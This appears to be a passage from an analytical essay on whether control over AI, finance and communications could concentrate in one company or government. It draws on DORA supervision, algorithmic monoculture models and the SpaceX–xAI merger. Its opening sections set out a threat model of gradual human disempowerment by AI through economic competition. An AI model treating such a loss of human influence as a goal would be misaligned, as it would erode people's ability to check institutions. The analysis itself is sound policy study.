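In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without a runaway leader or anyone who wants power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't work without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have always had it.

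The process starts with ordinary competition. Companies replace staff with AI because their rivals do, and those that insist on human supervision become too slow to compete. Wages have long made up around 60 per cent of American national income, so as they fall, people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want. Young people see less point in learning skills that AI will soon have, which makes them easier to replace.

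Governments have similar reasons to change. A government that raises £100 billion in tax, £80 billion of it from workers, loses £40 billion if strikes halve what workers pay. If AI companies came to pay £90 billion of the total and workers only £10 billion, the same strikes would cost it £5 billion. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has remained a democracy with large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

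One institution can't necessarily correct another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still afford to live, but they depend on the state for money while the state depends less on them. AI companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in ways that bring them more profit. Owning shares may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

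All this could happen with many powerful actors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Competition between these agents drives the process. One owner of all the world's AI could decide to keep people in their jobs, whereas ten rivals would each lose business by doing so. Preventing a central node could therefore make this problem worse.

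The process could still help a central node survive once it exists. Strikes, mass resignations and soldiers' refusal to obey have limited rulers, but they work only while the ruler needs the people involved. An actor that could replace those people would be harder to resist, however it reached the centre.

Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they don't claim that disempowerment is certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people were still essential to many kinds of work, people would keep much of their influence. The argument for disempowerment also depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If AI did 90 per cent of the work in a hospital and nurses did the rest, a nurses' strike could still close the hospital.

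### How fast can organisations change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what AI can do. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They want to reform such procedures, so they don't treat the present delays as permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) similarly compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that its use in safety-critical work lags far behind invention.

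Slow adoption makes it harder to turn a lead in AI into a central position elsewhere. If a bank takes three years to choose and install a new system, and the second-best developer is four months behind the best, the bank can wait for the second to catch up before signing a contract. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, which would undermine the assumption that ideas leak slowly.

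But Kulveit and colleagues argue that organisations that resist AI will lose out to those that don't. A new company with no human departments to reorganise could avoid many of the delays that an old one faces. This advantage is greater in software than in medicine, where the new company would need the same clinical trials as everyone else. Delays can also favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers and compliance staff that regulation requires.

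AI research is less exposed to these delays than most work, because a developer can use a new model internally without waiting for customers or, in many cases, regulators. But AI must also be able to do the research. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, and a growing gap between AI's performance on these and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. However, a developer can easily check whether a change makes its software faster or its training cheaper, so AI could speed up a good deal of research before it can write a paper that experts would accept.

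## Would the hubs of AI, finance and communications fall into the same hands?

A company that pulled far ahead in AI would still hold the hub of only one system. It would move its money through banks and reach many customers over other companies' networks. For one actor to become central to all three systems, its success in one has to help it win the others.

Suppose AI, finance and communications have one hub each, and the same five actors are equally likely to hold each hub. If holding one hub doesn't affect the chance of holding another, whoever holds the AI hub has a 1 in 5 chance of holding the finance hub, and the same chance of holding the communications hub. The probability that one actor holds all three is therefore 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25, or 4 per cent. If holding one hub raises the chance of getting each further one to 1/2, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 25 per cent. It exceeds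 50 per cent only if the chance of getting each further hub is above about 71 per cent.

Holding two of the three hubs is much weaker evidence that success carries over than holding all three. Even if success doesn't carry over at all, the chance that some actor holds at least two is 1 − 4/5 × 3/5, or 52 per cent. An actor is also more likely to have a hub in all three systems if each system has several hubs. If each system has hubs held by three of the five actors, the chance that at least one actor has a hub in all three is 82 per cent. This would matter less, however, because customers could avoid that actor by using the other two hubs in each system.

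The assumption of five equal candidates is generous because few actors could plausibly hold all three hubs. Banks, telephone companies and AI developers need different skills and licences.

### How success could carry over

Shared infrastructure is the most obvious way one company could become the hub of all three. The same data centres can run an AI model, a payment service and the software of a telephone network, so a company that already owns them can enter a new business cheaply. But competitors can often rent the same computers. Owning them is a decisive advantage only if the owner refuses to rent to competitors or charges them much more than it charges itself.

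A company can also use data from one system in another. A payment company that sees a shop's daily sales can spot trouble before a bank that sees only the shop's annual accounts, and an AI developer can train models on the posts of a social network it owns. This helps only where the data is useful in the second system and the law lets the company use it there.

Profits from one business can pay for losses in another. This matters most when outside investors are reluctant to fund the losses, since a promising business can otherwise raise the money without a rich parent company.

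Bundling lets a company offer a new service to customers it already has. In 2013, Tencent added payments to WeChat, the messaging app that most Chinese internet users came to rely on, and became one of the two dominant companies in Chinese mobile payments. The other, Alipay, grew out of Alibaba's shopping sites. Tencent and Alibaba both extended their earlier success into payments, but the market ended up with two hubs.

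A company can also become important to banks and telephone networks by selling to both rather than competing with them. This route fits emergent centralisation best, because it only requires each customer to choose a good supplier.

### Finance's shared suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. In November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisors used these registers to designate 19 suppliers as critical, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The criteria include how much essential financial activities depend on a supplier and whether suitable alternatives exist.

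The list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it also includes the telephone companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom and the data provider Bloomberg. Finance therefore depends on hubs in both computing and communications, but these hubs are run by many companies in different lines of business.

Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Banks would therefore still have most of their failures if they ran everything themselves, and they might have more. Suppose 100 banks each run their own computers, which fail on 1 per cent of days. On an average day, one bank is out of action. If all 100 move to the same supplier, which fails on 0.5 per cent of days, each bank has half as many failures, but all 100 fail together about twice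 a year.

Regulators worry mainly about simultaneous failures. EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026) lists external dependencies among the EU financial system's key vulnerabilities. Britain's similar regime began overseeing its first suppliers on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

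| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 19 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Who designates them | Three financial supervisors | The Treasury |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes and sometimes impose penalties | Set and enforce rules, demand information and investigate |
| Specialist AI developers | None by early December 2026 | None among the first four |

The British rules require suppliers to test how they would cope with severe disruption and to report incidents to regulators and affected customers, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Under both regimes, banks remain responsible for the risks of using a supplier.

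Neither regime caps a supplier's market share or makes it sell a business. The rules aim to make a central supplier safer, which could give banks another reason to choose it. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would probably meet the EU criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework, though there was no timetable. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a committee of British MPs had already urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

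Dependence on an AI developer can be hard to see, because banks often buy AI inside another company's software. Suppose 60 banks buy from six software firms, with ten customers each, and five of those firms use the same AI model. A fault in that model affects 50 banks, even though the banks' contracts are spread evenly across six firms.

### When everyone uses the same good algorithm

A shared supplier can do harm even when nothing breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a more accurate algorithm. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list.

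As a simplified example, suppose one candidate is outstanding and the many others are ordinary. A firm's own staff rank her first 50 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. Otherwise, she ranks too low for either firm to reach her. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| The firm uses | Competitor uses its own staff | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
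| Its own staff | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both use it, and each has a 35 per cent chance of hiring the best candidate. If both had relied on their own staff, each would have had a 37.5 per cent chance. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than either firm's staff, but now both firms make the same ones. In 30 per cent of cases neither firm hires the best candidate, compared with 25 per cent if both had relied on their staff.

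In this example, sharing the algorithm does harm only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm found her less than two thirds of the time, one firm would do better to keep its own staff. If it found her more than 75 per cent of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a harmful range exists under several standard models of how rankings go wrong. The loss was about 4 per cent in one of their examples and far smaller in another, which had three firms. Under one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another it can help.

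*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms choosing for themselves get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and algorithms there are, if each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings violate this condition badly enough, the loss has no limit.

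The same reasoning applies to loans. A good borrower whom one bank wrongly rejects can usually try another, but not if every bank uses the same model. Banks, employers and telephone companies could each adopt the same model because it was the most accurate, and its developer would then influence decisions in several systems without owning any of them. The developer's customers may not notice the harm of sharing a model, because each would do worse if it alone switched.

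### SpaceX, the closest corporate case

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has businesses in AI, finance and communications. It runs the satellite internet service Starlink. In February 2026, it bought Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and had bought his social network X in March 2025. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*.

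In communications, Starlink had 13.6 million subscribers and 11,100 satellites at the end of September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. Its subscriber count is equal to less than 1 per cent of the world's roughly 1.5 billion fixed broadband subscriptions. But Starlink operates more than half of all working satellites and is a chokepoint for customers who have no good substitute. In 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

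SpaceX's AI business looks larger than its share of AI users. Its revenue almost tripled in one quarter to $7.56 billion, more than half of the company's total (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). But some of that revenue comes from leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it partly reflects other developers' demand for computing. Grok, xAI's model, was about seven months behind the leading model in August. In an earlier survey of 100 technology chiefs at large companies, 78 per cent used OpenAI's products and 44 per cent used Anthropic's, while xAI's share was negligible, according to The Decoder.

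SpaceX has no hub in finance. Its payment service, X Money, was available only by invitation to paying members of X in July 2026. ABC News' *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026) explains that X Money isn't a bank and relies on Cross River Bank for banking services. X Money faces established competitors such as Venmo, Zelle and Cash App. *Elon Musk's 'bank' is live. What it needs to threaten fintechs* (Adams, 2026) reports that analysts thought X Money needed to offer broader financial services to thrive.

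X Money illustrates both bundling and its limits. It pays 6 per cent interest on deposits of at least $1,000, but only to people who also pay X at least $8 a month, or $96 a year. Someone who joins just for the interest needs to deposit $1,600 to cover that fee, or more than $4,800 to do better than with an account that pays 4 per cent. Someone who already pays for X gains once they deposit $1,000. The offer should therefore attract existing members much more easily than the majority of people, who aren't members.

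SpaceX's capital carried over to xAI more clearly. Before the merger, xAI was spending about $1 billion a month more than it took in. SpaceX earned around $8 billion in 2025 before interest, tax and depreciation, according to Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*, enough to cover about eight months of that shortfall. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that much of xAI's small revenue came from Musk's other businesses. Starlink's success kept xAI going but hasn't made it the leader in AI.

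SpaceX invested $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times its operating profit, so it depends heavily on lenders and shareholders to fund its plans.

An analyst quoted by Axios expects rockets, satellite broadband and AI to "reinforce each other". The strongest version of this argument relies on data centres in orbit, which Musk predicted would be the cheapest source of AI computing within two to three years. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, doubted that companies would move their computing into orbit. For now, SpaceX leases computers on the ground, a business that doesn't require satellites.

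The mergers were also planned. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *'Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale'*, point out that Musk had previously used his control of several companies to combine them, as when Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity. He wanted to join these businesses and had the power to do so, so the mergers meet Curren's definition of design. The millions of people who chose Starlink for their own reasons did not choose to attach it to a social network. SpaceX therefore shows that one actor can enter all three fields, but it is not an example of separate choices putting the hubs in the same hands.

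### A government as the common holder

A government can have authority over the hubs of several systems even if rival companies own them, so all the hubs are much more likely to fall under one government than under one company. Suppose three of the five actors in the first example are in one country, and each of the other two is in a country of its own. If success doesn't carry over at all, the chance that one company holds all three hubs is still 4 per cent, but the chance that all three are in the same country is (3/5)³ + 2 × (1/5)³, or 23 per cent.

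Among countries, the United States comes closest to being the hub of all three. It has jurisdiction over dollar clearing, the three largest cloud companies, SpaceX, and the developers of the leading AI models. Nobody had to plan this combination, because founders went where they could find investors, engineers and customers, and success in one industry helped supply all three to the next. The government did deliberately help some of these industries, for example through military contracts.

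European regulators have much less authority over the same companies. Britain designated the European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but their American parents make the main decisions. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. Regulators can inspect or penalise a subsidiary, but its parent is subject to orders from American courts.

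China's government has more direct and deliberate control over its domestic hubs. It controls the country's largest banks and three main telephone companies, and can regulate every AI developer there. Its authority over foreign users is much weaker, because most of the world's payments and cloud computing don't go through Chinese companies.

Jurisdiction still gives a government less control than ownership gives a company. An owner can tell managers to change a product tomorrow, whereas an American official needs a law that covers the case, and the company can challenge the order in court. Authority is also divided, since the Treasury handles sanctions, the Commerce Department restricts exports, and courts approve many demands for data. A president who could direct all of them, and whom judges rarely stopped, would be much closer to controlling all three systems alone. That president could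 then use the surveillance and exclusion that Farrell and Newman describe across all three.

### What keeps the hubs apart

Some laws separate industries on purpose. American law has long kept most commercial companies from owning ordinary banks, and the EU's Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from combining personal data across their services without users' consent. Such rules limit ownership better than they limit partnerships. X Money can offer accounts through Cross River Bank without SpaceX owning a bank, but Cross River has to obey banking regulators and could end the arrangement.

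Governments have also stopped a communications company from becoming a hub in finance. In 2019, Facebook, which had more than two billion users, announced a digital currency called Libra. Central banks and finance ministers objected, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal withdrew within months. The project sold its assets in 2022 without launching the currency. Facebook had enough users to make bundling work, so the case is good evidence that political resistance can outweigh that advantage. It is weaker evidence that governments would stop a supplier from becoming a hub. Facebook announced its plan, while cloud companies became important to banks one contract at a time, and regulators began to supervise them only after they were hard to replace.

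Competitors also limit one actor's ability to hold several hubs at once. Anthropic leases computers from SpaceX but has other suppliers, so SpaceX would lose a large customer if it used the lease to hold Anthropic back. Customers can also protect themselves by using several suppliers. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that regulators and risk officers see dependence on a few technology companies as a barrier to resilience. But adding a second American supplier doesn't reduce a clearing house's exposure to American law.
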